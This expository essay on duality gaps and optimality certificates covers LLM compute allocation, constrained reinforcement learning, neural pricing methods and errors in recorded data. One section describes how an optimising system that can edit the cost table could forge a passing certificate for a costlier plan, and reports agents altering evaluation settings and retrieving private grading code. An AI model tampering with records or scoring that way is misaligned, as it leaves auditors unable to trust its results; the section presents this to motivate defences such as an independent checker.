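In some problems, no prices can close the gap between the bound and the best achievable value, usually because decisions are all-or-nothing. For example, a truck either leaves or stays, and a job is either assigned to a machine or not. In other cases, better prices can tighten a loose bound, and a penalty for using information about the future can lower a bound that is too high because it assumes hindsight.

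### Why whole boxes cause no trouble

Indivisible goods don't always create a gap. Suppose the medicine comes in sealed boxes, and every supply and demand is a whole number of boxes. The linear program allows fractions of a box, but at least one of its cheapest plans ships only whole boxes.

To see why, suppose a cheapest plan has some fractional shipments. Each depot's shipments add up to a whole number, so a depot with one fractional shipment must have another. The same is true of each clinic. We can therefore follow fractional routes from depot to clinic to depot until we return to a place we have already visited, forming a loop. We can then add a small amount to alternate routes in the loop and subtract it from the rest, which keeps all the totals the same. This can't change the cost, because then either this change or its opposite would give a cheaper plan. We can therefore increase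 the amount until one of the shipments reaches a whole number, and repeat the process until no fractions remain.

Whole-number limits on single routes keep the bounds exact even when boxes cannot be split, because a shipment reaches its limit before it can exceed it. This covers the bounds for the clinics, including the one for the van that carries 10 units. The argument fails for a limit on total driving hours, because moving goods around a loop keeps the totals right but may take more hours. The cheapest plan may then need fractional shipments.

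### Two jobs and one machine

Suppose a machine has 10 hours available. Two jobs each take 6 hours and earn 6. The machine can finish only one of them, so the optimum is 6. If we charge a price $\lambda\ge0$ per hour, the upper bound is

$$10\lambda+2\max(0,\ 6-6\lambda).$$

The ceiling is 12 at a price of 0, 11 at 0.5, 10 at 1 and 15 at 1.5. Its lowest value is 10, which the machine could earn if it could do one job and two-thirds of the other. The optimum is 6, and the difference of 4 is the integrality gap.

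A policy that accepts one job is optimal here, but it earns 6 against a ceiling of 10, so its measured gap is 40%. If the machine instead had ten one-hour jobs worth 1 each, the ceiling would again be 10, but a policy that earned 6 would have wasted 4. A gap of 40% therefore doesn't show how bad a policy is, although a gap of 2% would prove that it loses at most 2%, even when jobs are indivisible.

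### Why the gap can shrink with more items

The gap matters less when the same machine has more hours and more jobs of the same kind.

| Jobs | Hours | Ceiling | Optimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 4% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 996 | 0.4% |

The best fractional plan accepts jobs in order of earnings per hour, highest first, until the hours run out. Only the last job accepted can be split. Dropping it leaves a feasible plan that earns less than the ceiling by at most that job's value. The gap therefore stays below the value of the most valuable job, however many jobs there are.

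The Shapley–Folkman theorem extends this idea to sums of many sets, and it has a simple counterpart in allocation problems. Suppose each of $N$ items must be assigned to one of several options, and $m$ constraints link the items. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner, where there are at most as many non-zero quantities as constraints, here $N+m$. Each item needs at least one non-zero quantity, so at most $m$ items can be split between options.

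The gap per item shrinks as the number of items grows if $m$ stays fixed and replacing a split item with a whole option loses little value. It need not shrink if each new item adds its own constraint. With 100 machines, each with 10 hours and its own pair of six-hour jobs, the ceiling is 1,000 and the optimum is 600, so the gap is still 40% of the ceiling.

### A claim of zero gap for a language model's queries

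A language model can answer a question several times and return the most common answer. This helps with some questions and wastes computing time on others. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts for each question, aiming for the highest average accuracy for a given average number of attempts.

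With a price $\lambda$ per unit of computing cost, each question becomes a separate problem. Let $A_i(b)$ be the accuracy on question $i$ with $b$ attempts, $C(b)$ their cost and $B$ the average budget. The upper bound is

$$G(\lambda)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_b\big[A_i(b)-\lambda C(b)\big]+\lambda B.$$

The lowest such bound can exceed the optimum even with a single query, although Zhai and colleagues state that the two are equal for every budget. Suppose the budget is 1, and the options are to spend nothing and earn nothing, or to spend 2 and earn 10. Only the first option fits the budget, so the optimum is 0. The bound is $\lambda+\max(0,10-2\lambda)$, which is lowest at $\lambda=5$, where it equals 5. Dividing the earnings by 20 would turn them into accuracies, but the gap would remain.

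The error is in how the proof treats mixed allocations, which give a query each option with some probability. According to the proof, a mixed allocation can't be a corner of the linear program, because a little probability can be shifted between two options in either direction. But if the allocation already uses the whole budget, shifting probability towards the more expensive option overspends. In the example, the best mixed allocation is a corner. It gives each option a probability of one half, and on average it spends 1 and earns 5.

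An unmixed allocation reaches the bound only if every query gets an option that is best at the price $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ times the unspent budget is zero. The claim therefore holds for only two kinds of budget: those large enough for the best price to be zero, and those that can be spent exactly by choosing among the options that are best at $\lambda$.

On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, the best allocation needed only 1.765 attempts per question, so budgets of 2 and 3 had no effect. On the harder MATH problems, the prices the researchers found usually missed the target slightly. For example, with one model and a budget of 3, the allocation used 2.835 attempts. To hit a budget exactly on average, they use a mixed allocation, choosing at random between the allocations from two neighbouring prices.

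The mistake has little practical effect here. The queries share one budget, so at most one of them needs to be split. Giving that query its cheaper option loses at most one correct answer. Each experiment uses 200 questions, so the gap is at most half a percentage point.

The allocation chosen at a given price is also optimal for the number of attempts it uses, because any allocation that was more accurate with no more attempts would have scored better at that price. For the model DeepSeek-V3 on MATH, a price of 0.021 led to an allocation with 1.95 attempts per question and an accuracy of 57.1%. For a budget of 2, the unused 0.05 attempts raise the upper bound by about 0.1 percentage points, to 57.2%. A small trained classifier, which chose the number of attempts from easily computed features of each question, reached 56.2%, at most about one percentage point below the optimum. Giving every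 question two attempts reached only 51.7%. These figures depend on estimated accuracies, and each estimate for 16 attempts comes from only three votes.

### Average limits and daily limits

Mixing closes the gap only if the limit applies to an average. Tossing a coin for the single query spends 1 on average but 2 half the time, which may be acceptable for a monthly computing bill. For the machine, doing both jobs on two days out of three and one job on the third would average 10 hours and earn 10 a day. But doing both jobs takes 12 hours, and the two extra hours can't come from another day.

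Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning also limits other totals, such as energy use or damage, usually on average. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that a broad class of randomised policies has no gap, even though the problem isn't convex in the policy. If one policy averages a reward of 10 and uses 2 units of energy, and another averages 0 and uses none, choosing between them at random can achieve every combination on the line between those two points. The set of achievable averages therefore has no dents. If policies can't randomise, the set may have dents, and then there can be a gap.

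A neural network can represent only some policies, but Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is still approximately zero if the network is flexible enough. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for risk-averse goals, such as maximising the average of the worst 5% of rewards. Their result requires policies that satisfy the constraints with room to spare over a range of risk thresholds. The remaining gap is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the network's error in imitating an arbitrary policy and a reward's weight is multiplied by $\gamma$ for each step of delay. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the imitation error is multiplied by 100.

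A zero gap doesn't make the ceiling easy to calculate. At a given price, the ceiling depends on the policy that maximizes the reward minus the priced costs. Training usually produces a good policy but no proof that it is the best. If a better one exists, the calculated ceiling is too low. Paternain and colleagues also caution that their theorem doesn't mean the problem can always be solved.

### When the model is uncertain

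The gap can return even for limits that apply only on average if a policy must guarantee its results under several possible models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, "work" and "service". Each step at work earns a reward of 1, and each step in service earns a credit of 1. At work, a policy can stay or try to enter service, and an attempt fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step in service, the system returns to work. Each step counts half as much as the one before.

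The policy must earn a minimum number of credits in the worst case, and it should maximise its worst-case reward. The worst case for credits is a failure probability of 0.75, but for reward it is 0.25, because successful attempts take time away from work. The two guarantees therefore rest on different models, only one of which can be true.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a minimum of 1 credit, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9, so their reported gap of 21/22 doesn't describe a feasible problem. Their formulas also give a gap at a feasible minimum of 0.1. The best policy then attempts to enter service about 42% of the time and guarantees a reward of 1.727. The lowest upper bound from the dual is 1.755, so an optimal policy appears to be 1.6% below the optimum.

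Randomising once at the start closes this gap. With probability 0.45 the system always attempts to enter service, and otherwise it never does. This guarantees an average of 0.1 credits and an average reward of 1.755. If the failure probability were known, randomising at every step would work just as well. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier proof that randomising at the start restores strong duality, but they regard this as a change to the problem. An auditor therefore needs to know which kinds of randomisation the real policy may use.

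### When prices leave a tie

Even with a zero gap and perfect prices, a tie can leave the right allocation unclear, as with the seats whose buyers offered exactly the bid price. Changing the price slightly may not help. With 100 copies of the query that can spend 2 to earn 10, and an average budget of 1, the best allocation buys the expensive option for 50 of them. At the best price of 5, both options have a net value of 0 for every query, but at 4.9 the expensive option is better for all 100, and at 5.1 it is better for none.

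Zhai and colleagues break ties in favour of the cheaper option. This ensures that spending never rises when the price rises, but it can leave much of the budget unused. Another approach is to raise the price after overspending and lower it after underspending, so that the program alternates between the tied options.

The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, where a fixed price amounts to a fixed weight on each reward. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies the limits of learning with such weights and rules out a duality gap as the cause.

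Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, encounter ties in a different problem. They train networks to choose measurements, such as soil samples for locating the highest concentration of copper, and to reach a required probability of success with as few measurements as possible. They prove that the gap is zero if the learner may randomise between strategies and at least one strategy exceeds the required probability.

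If several strategies tie at the best price, Russo and colleagues need another condition to guarantee that one of them is both feasible and optimal. The set of near-best combinations of sample count and success probability must include its boundary. Otherwise, strategies might get ever closer to the ideal combination without any reaching it. The theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists, but finding it is a separate task.

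Ties matter to a developer who hopes to read the plan off the prices, but they don't weaken a certificate.

### Closing the gap with branches and cuts

Branching divides a problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If a plan leaves out job 1, it can earn at most 6. If it includes job 1, four hours remain, and the ceiling is 6 + 4 = 10. This second case can be divided again. Job 1 alone earns 6, and doing both jobs is impossible because they would need 12 hours. No plan can therefore earn more than 6. The certificate is now a list of cases with prices for each, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

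The list of cases can become enormous. Suppose 101 jobs each take 2 hours and earn 2, and the machine has 101 hours. The best plan does 50 jobs and earns 100, but the upper bound from prices is 101. Within a case, the bound falls to 100 only when at least 51 jobs are refused, and the case becomes impossible only when at least 51 are accepted. Every case must therefore specify whether to accept or refuse each of at least 51 jobs, so a complete list has at least $2^{51}$ cases, which is more than 2 quadrillion.

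A cut is an extra constraint that excludes some fractional plans but no real ones. In this problem every real plan earns an even number, so none can earn more than 100, and this observation replaces the whole list. For the original two jobs, the cut is that the machine can do at most one of them. If we set a price of 6 on this limit, each job earns 6 and is charged 6, which leaves nothing. The ceiling is then 6 × 1 = 6, which equals the optimum.

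Cuts are not always this easy to find, and an exact description of the real plans may need exponentially many of them. Whether they are worth finding depends on the auditor's tolerance. A policy that does 50 of the 101 jobs is within 1% of the simple ceiling, so an auditor who allows a 5% gap doesn't need any cuts.

A neural network can safely choose which case to divide next, because a poor choice only adds cases to check. But if the network proposes a cut, the cut needs a proof that it is valid, since an invalid cut could exclude the best plan and push the upper bound below the optimum.

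### Neural Certificate Pricing

Chen, Zhang and Qian (2026), in *Neural Certificate Pricing for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, train a network to imitate the combined effect of missing cuts. The network predicts a price adjustment for each decision, such as assigning a job to a machine. A conventional procedure then solves an easier problem with the adjusted costs and returns a share for each decision. Training lowers the original cost of these shares, so the network needs no solved examples.

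The word "certificate" in the method's name refers to feasibility. If the shares pass a consistency test, they are a mixture of feasible solutions. The mixture can't have a lower cost than the lowest-cost one of these solutions, so its cost is an upper bound on the minimum cost. The method doesn't provide the lower bound that an auditor needs.

In the two-job problem, the cut charged each job 6, and multiplying that charge by the limit of one job gave the ceiling of 6. From the charges alone, we would calculate a ceiling of 0, which is false. The network likewise outputs the adjustments without the cuts that would justify them, so nobody can turn them directly into a valid bound. Neural dual bounds, by contrast, are valid whatever their network outputs.

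Chen, Zhang and Qian also prove that, under certain regularity conditions, halving a small error in the adjustments cuts its effect on cost to about a quarter near a point where training has settled. This effect is measured against the cost at that point, which may itself be above the optimum. They treat this excess as a separate structural gap and show that it disappears if the adjustments match the prices of the right cuts. They acknowledge that predicting those prices accurately is essentially as hard as describing all the missing cuts.

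Even the feasibility guarantee doesn't cover every use of the method. One test problem is to choose as many points in a network as possible without choosing two that share a link. The easier problem requires the shares in each fully linked group to add up to at most 1. In a ring of five points, giving every point a share of one half satisfies this rule and totals 2.5, but no valid choice contains more than two points, so these shares can't be a mixture of valid choices. The researchers note that their rule is too loose, and a separate greedy procedure makes the final choice valid.

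The results are still good. In one test, the program had to assign jobs to machines with limited capacity. It kept the one, two or three most promising machines for each job, and a conventional solver then had five seconds to find the best assignment among them. The table gives the average excess over the known optimum on 60 problems.

| Machines kept per job | Rounding the linear program | Fast-T2T, a rival neural method | Neural Certificate Pricing |
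|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20% | 3.75% | 1.04% |
| 2 | 0.48% | 0.40% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.015% | 0.017% |

With three machines per job, the new method found the exact optimum in 52 of the 60 problems, taking 0.12 seconds per problem compared with 28 seconds for Fast-T2T. But this count relies on optima that were already known. On a new problem, the user would have a feasible assignment but no proof of its quality. Li and Hai (2026), in *CASP*, warn that relying on an unchecked prediction loses every worst-case guarantee.

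Another test was to find the path with the lowest total weight through a network with some negative-weight links, without visiting any point twice. On one family of networks with 100 points, the new method's paths had an average total weight of −71.2, compared with −57.4 for the best rival search. The researchers had no exact solutions to compare with at this size.

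## Whether the costs and quantities are the right ones

Every bound so far assumes the figures in the problem are correct. The auditor's certificate depends on six unit costs, two stock levels and three orders that somebody entered in the agency's records. If one of these figures is wrong, her arithmetic still holds, but she has certified the policy for a different problem from the one the agency faces.

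### Errors in the unit costs

Suppose each true unit cost lies within $\eta$ of the recorded one, and a plan moves $m$ units in total. The policy's true bill is then at most $\eta m$ above its recorded bill. Every other plan truly costs at least its recorded cost minus $\eta m$, so the true optimum is at least $D-\eta m$, where $D$ is the dual bound. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{true loss}\ \le\ (\text{recorded bill}+\eta m)-(D-\eta m)\ =\ \text{certified gap}+2\eta m.$$

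If the clinics' costs may be off by 0.25, the extra term is 2 × 0.25 × 80 = 40, which raises the certified loss from 20 to 60. A loss of 60 is 15% of the lowered bound of 400, three times what the agency tolerates.

The formula gives a conservative bound because it lets the same route cost more in the policy's plan and less in the rival plan. In this example, the auditor can get a tighter bound from the loop that caused the waste. The policy could have saved (5 + 9) − (4 + 8) = 2 per unit on 10 units. If each of those four costs is off by at most 0.25, the saving lies between 1 and 3 per unit, and the waste between 10 and 30. The set of feasible plans has only four corners, and checking them all confirms that no plan beats the policy by more than 30. Large networks have far too many corners to check, so an auditor may have to settle for the formula's bound.

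Some errors in the recorded costs do no harm. If every road into Z costs 1 more than the records show, every plan costs 30 more, so the policy's loss is still 20.

If an agency knows a range for each cost, the auditor can use prices that are valid at the bottom of every range, since these are valid for any costs within the ranges, and compare their bound with the policy's bill at the top of every range. *Heuristics for the Worst Optimal Value of Interval Transportation Problems* (Radová Garajová and Rada, 2026) studies problems in which supplies and demands have ranges too. Finding the lowest possible optimum takes a single linear program. Finding the highest is NP-hard when some combinations of supply and demand are infeasible, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The paper's exact procedure examines up to 80 combinations for two depots and three clinics, but more than $10^{25}$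 for a network the size of Tolstoi's.

The auditor needs the lowest optimum, which is easy to compute. The highest optimum is hard to compute, and would interest a treasurer who wants to know how expensive a perfectly planned year could be. When orders vary as well as costs, though, the lowest optimum may come from a day with very small orders, so it is a poor benchmark for a busy day.

### Errors in stocks and orders

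Errors in the recorded orders can make a plan infeasible, unlike errors in the costs. Suppose X and Z each need 25 units, but the records show 20 and 30. The policy's plan then leaves X five units short, so no lower bound on the cost of feasible plans applies to it.

If the agency finds the mistake in time, it can redirect the surplus. The old prices are still valid, and the duality gap is still the sum of shipments times slack. Redirecting $\delta$ units therefore adds at most $\delta$ times the largest slack on any route to the gap. The largest slack in the example is 2, so redirecting five units raises the certified loss from 20 to at most 30. If depot A sends those five units to X instead of Z, the loss stays at 20, because neither route has slack. The bill falls to 415 and the bound to 395. The same argument covers stock in the wrong depot.

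The argument doesn't cover a wrong total. If the clinics need 90 units and the depots hold 80, no plan can fill every order, and somebody has to decide who goes without. Transport costs don't help with that decision. The argument also doesn't help if a clinic has deliberately misstated its order, as the bidders did in the auctions, and nobody finds out.

### Estimating quantities from a sample

A planner without a complete list of orders may estimate demand from a sample. Suppose half of all patients live at X and half at Y, one kilometre apart, and each place already holds the right stock. Nothing needs to move, so the true minimum is 0. In a random sample of 100 patients, the number from each place will differ from 50 by about four on average, so a plan based on the sample would move about 4% of the stock one kilometre.

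On average, the optimal cost computed from random samples is at least the true optimal cost, because the best prices for a sample also fit its random variation. A lower bound computed from the same sample therefore tends to be too high.

The auditor can avoid this by fixing valid prices first and then drawing a fresh sample, as Huh did with simulated futures. The bound is then an ordinary average, so its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ samples, however complicated the distribution is. At the prices of 4, 4 and 9, the price at a randomly chosen patient's clinic has a standard deviation of about 2.4. With 1,000 sampled patients, the estimated bound for 80 units has a standard error of about 6 on a total of 420.

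A fresh sample removes the bias, but it can't tighten the bound that poor prices give, and finding good prices may take a great deal of data. With $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, one can tell apart only about $n$ boxes, each about $n^{-1/d}$ wide. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) uses this to prove that, in three or more dimensions, no method can make the transport distance between an estimated distribution and the true one shrink faster than $n^{-1/d}$ in the worst case. The proof starts with a nearly uniform distribution and makes it slightly lopsided inside each box. With about one sample per box, no method can tell which way each box leans, and correcting a wrong guess means moving mass across roughly the width of the box. At this rate, halving the distance takes 8 times as many samples in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

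Real data are often easier to handle than this worst case. Peyré notes that the relevant dimension is that of the set the data occupy, so patients spread over a map are a two-dimensional problem however many columns their records have. A sufficiently smooth distribution can also cut the factor of 1,024 to 64.

The optimal cost between two different distributions can be easier to estimate than the distributions themselves. Hundrieser, Mordant and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Transport under Estimated Costs*, cite a result for squared distances in which the average overestimate shrinks as $n^{-2/d}$, so halving it in ten dimensions takes 32 times as many samples. They also analyse the case where the costs are estimated too. For large samples, and under conditions that keep the dimension low, the error in the optimal cost has two parts, the cost errors on the routes that an optimal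 plan uses and the quantity errors weighted by the dual prices.

Learning the plan is harder than learning its cost. In *Statistical Estimation of Monge Transport Maps via Brenier Potentials*, Cazelles, Pauwels and Portales (2026) prove an upper bound on the error of roughly $n^{-1/(4d)}$ under mild conditions, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the dimension. In ten dimensions, halving that bound would take about a trillion times as many samples. They don't know whether the rate can be improved. If the destinations form a finite list, however, the number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially with dimension.

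The transport cost is also easier to estimate when one of the distributions is a finite list of points. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (2022) shows that the simpler of the two distributions sets the rate of convergence. *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that this is because one only has to learn the potential on the simpler side, and the c-transform gives the other. With three clinics, that potential is three numbers, even if the supply is spread over a hundred-dimensional space. According to *Sample complexity of optimal transport barycenters with discrete support* (2025), the error in the cost then shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

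### A policy made of a few prices

The same economy applies to a policy that consists of little more than its prices. *Optimal Efficiency-Envy Trade-Off via Optimal Transport* (Yin and Kroer, 2022) considers a tool Facebook uses to notify users about opportunities to donate blood. Each user receives a notification about one blood bank. The platform wants as many donations as possible, but each bank must appear in a fixed share of the notifications so that inconveniently located banks aren't left out.

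For each bank, the best policy adds a fixed adjustment, called a dual price, to the user's estimated chance of donating there, then picks the bank with the highest total. With five banks, five numbers define the whole policy, no matter how many users it serves.

Such a policy has little capacity to overfit a sample. Yin and Kroer prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to find prices for $n$ recipients whose dual value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The proof assumes a bound on the best prices. For five recipients and an accuracy of 0.01, the formula gives 50,000 samples, whereas a grid with a spacing of 0.01 over the recipients' valuations has $10^{10}$ cells. Doubling the number of recipients doubles the number of samples to 100,000 but raises the number of cells to $10^{20}$. In their experiments, the error fell faster than the theorem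 guarantees.

The theorem is about how tight the dual bound is. It doesn't directly limit how far the learned policy's allocations can deviate from the required shares on new users.

### When a network predicts the costs

The blood-donation policy also depends on estimates of who will donate where, which Yin and Kroer assume come from the platform's own models. Sampling errors in these estimates can become systematic, because the policy favors options whose chances of donation are overestimated.

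Suppose ten hauliers would each charge 5 per unit, but a network's predictions for them range from 4 to 6. A policy that minimises predicted cost hires the haulier predicted to charge 4, and dual prices computed from the same predictions confirm that this choice is optimal. The agency, which now pays 5 per unit, expects to save 1 per unit but will save nothing. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

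In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities with limited places, in a setting where no policy could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. They then applied a published matching algorithm and evaluated it with a predictive model, as its designers had done. The estimated gain was about 60%, though no gain was possible. Published estimates for real refugee programmes range from 22% to 75%. Of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues found in *Management Science*, all but two relied on this kind of evaluation.

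A common safeguard is to select the policy using one model and evaluate it using another trained on separate data. This removes errors due to chance in one half of the data. Both models can still share a bias, for example because both pull uncertain predictions towards zero, and the policy will then favour assignments whose gain both overestimate. Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even if the models are accurate on past data, the past assignments were random and the data are split.

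The best reply is to measure outcomes independently of the model. If past refugees went to cities by lottery, an evaluator can look only at those the lottery sent where the policy would have sent them, and weight each by the inverse of the probability of that assignment. The method requires known probabilities, and it discards most of the data (about nine cases in ten if there are ten equally likely cities), so the estimate is noisy. Even so, after Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, the team behind one of the refugee algorithms produced estimates of this kind, which established that the algorithm's gains were real.

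The agency can also calibrate the loss itself. Once the trucks return, it knows the true costs and can calculate how much each day's plan lost compared with the best plan in hindsight. Conformal prediction, which tightened the power-grid bounds, then gives an upper limit on the next day's loss that holds with a chosen probability. This assumes that the next day is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

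Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Residuals*, refine this idea. They point out that a large error in predicted costs may leave the best plan unchanged, whereas a small one may tip the choice to a worse plan. Their method calibrates a quantity that is never smaller than the loss, which gives a threshold $r$. It then takes account of the margin $\Gamma$ by which the chosen plan beats the next-best corner plan at the predicted costs. With the chosen probability, the loss is at most

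$$\max(0,\ r-2\Gamma).$$

Suppose the clinics' six costs are predictions, and a policy picks the plan that costs 420. The next-best corner plan costs 440, so the margin is 20. With a threshold of 50, the loss is at most 10, and with a threshold of 40 or less, it is zero. Zhao and colleagues' method can also choose a more cautious plan when the margin is too small. In tests on a packing problem, this reduced the 95th-percentile loss by 9.1%.

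*Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* (2026) cites a similar result for a planner who guards against the worst costs in a calibrated set. With the probability chosen for the calibration, the planner's worst-case cost exceeds the best cost in hindsight by at most the diameter of the set times the sensitivity of the total cost to the unit costs. If each unit cost is known to within $\eta$, the diameter is $2\eta$ and the sensitivity is $m$, so the bound is again $2\eta m$.

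These guarantees fail when future conditions no longer resemble past ones, for example when fuel prices jump. The policy itself may also cause the change.

### When the policy shapes the demand

Suppose a shortage leaves clinic Z with 20 units for a month when its patients need 30. The clinic hands out all 20, so its records show consumption of 20. A forecasting network trained on consumption then predicts demand of 20, the policy ships 20, and the next month's records match the forecast. If depot A ships ten fewer units as a result, the lowest possible bill falls from 420 to 330. The old prices certify this plan with a gap of zero every month, even though a third of Z's need goes unmet.

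The agency needs a measure of need that its own deliveries can't lower. Clinics could count the patients they turn away, although people who expect an empty shelf may stop coming. A field trial can also capture the feedback, because demand has time to respond. The Sierra Leone trial compared whole districts, so its result includes any such response. But a trial is slow, and the agency would have to repeat it after major changes to the policy.

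A robust bound can allow for some feedback from the agency's choices to demand. Suppose those choices could move up to five units of demand from Z to X or Y. Each unit moved lowers the dual bound by 9 − 4 = 5, so the bound falls from 420 to 395. A plan that costs 420 therefore costs at most 25 more than the cheapest plan for any pattern of demand the agency could have brought about. However, the agency needs some way to know the limit of five. The cheaper pattern may also be worse for patients, because the agency saves 5 per unit by having them walk from Z to X for their medicine.

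### When the system can edit the records

A policy that can edit the cost table can pass the check with a bad plan. Suppose it sends all 30 units from depot A to Z, and supplies X and Y from B. This plan costs 460, which is 40 more than necessary. If the policy changes the recorded cost from A to X from 4 to 6, prices of 0 and −1 for the depots and 6, 4 and 9 for the clinics become valid. They give a dual value of 460, which equals the plan's cost, so the plan passes as optimal.

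The change won't show up in the hauliers' invoices, because nothing travels from A to X. Invoices can confirm the costs of the routes a plan uses, but the lower bound also depends on the costs of routes it doesn't use. An optimising system could also make this change without intending to deceive, if its training rewards small gaps and it can edit the table.

A system might instead interfere with the scoring. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that five of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers in July 2026, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

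The checker for a transport plan is small enough to run on a separate machine, with its own copy of the costs that the policy can't alter. This protects the costs from later changes, but not from errors already present when the auditor copied them. She can also ask hauliers for quotes on unused routes chosen at random. The plan above leaves three routes unused, so a single quote has a one-in-three chance of exposing the edit. In a network with thousands of unused routes, she would need many more quotes. Cost ranges protect her only if they come from a source the system can't influence.

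### Near-optimal and acceptable

Even with accurate records, an agency may have good reason to reject a plan that passes. Suppose two blood banks must each receive half of the notifications. Half of the users are keen, with a 10% chance of donating at bank A and a 9% chance at bank B. The other half have a 2% chance at either bank. For every 100 users, the platform can expect the following donations.

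| Allocation | Bank A | Bank B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keen users to A, the rest to B | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Half of each group to each bank | 3 | 2.75 | 5.75 |

The maximum total is 6, and 5.75 is 4.2% below it. Both allocations therefore pass at a tolerance of 5%, although bank B gets nearly three times as many donations under one as under the other. If keen users were equally likely to donate at either bank, both allocations would total 6 and pass even at a tolerance of zero.

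Yin and Kroer measure the difference as envy. A recipient envies another if it values the other's allocation more than its own, after adjusting for the share each is supposed to get. Under the first allocation, bank B could expect 4.5 donations from A's users and gets 1 from its own, so its envy is 3.5. Under the second, neither bank envies the other.

The platform can limit envy by adding constraints to the problem. Each limit then gets a dual price, and the best policy still assigns each user to the bank with the highest adjusted score. Yin and Kroer prove that strong duality holds, so the constrained problem has its own exact ceiling. If the platform allows no envy in the example, the ceiling falls to 5.75, and the allocation that earned 6 is no longer feasible.

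In tests on a blood-donation simulator based on the geography and population of San Francisco, with five recipients, removing all envy reduced welfare only slightly. The loss was larger in an artificial example with two recipients, but half of that loss was enough to remove 65% of the envy. Reducing envy tends to sacrifice little welfare when recipients value the same items almost equally and one of them wins nearly all the good ones by a small margin, as bank A does.

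The bound accounted for envy only because someone had defined it and written it into the problem. Suppose the road from depot B to clinic Z crosses a mountain pass, and the agency has not considered the danger to its drivers, which it would value at 3 per unit.

| Plan | Units from B to Z | Recorded cost | Cost including the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified optimum | 20 | 420 | 480 |
| The policy's plan | 10 | 440 | 470 |
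| All of A's stock to Z | 0 | 460 | 460 |

Counting the danger as a cost reverses the ranking of the three plans. The plan with the perfect certificate becomes the worst, and the plan the auditor would have rejected becomes optimal. The omission is a cost error of 3 on one route. The formula with $2\eta m$ would cover it if $\eta$ were set to 3, but no one had reason to choose that value, because an error range for transport charges won't include a harm that nobody has classed as a cost.

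Once the agency has noticed the danger, it can add 3 to the route's cost or limit the number of units that cross the pass. A limit avoids putting a price on a driver's safety, and the bound can account for it as it did for the van's capacity. Noticing the danger is a separate task that usually falls to people who know the road. Yin and Kroer recommend more rigorous tests on past data before anyone uses their method for something as critical as blood donation, because it may have unintended effects on measures they didn't study.
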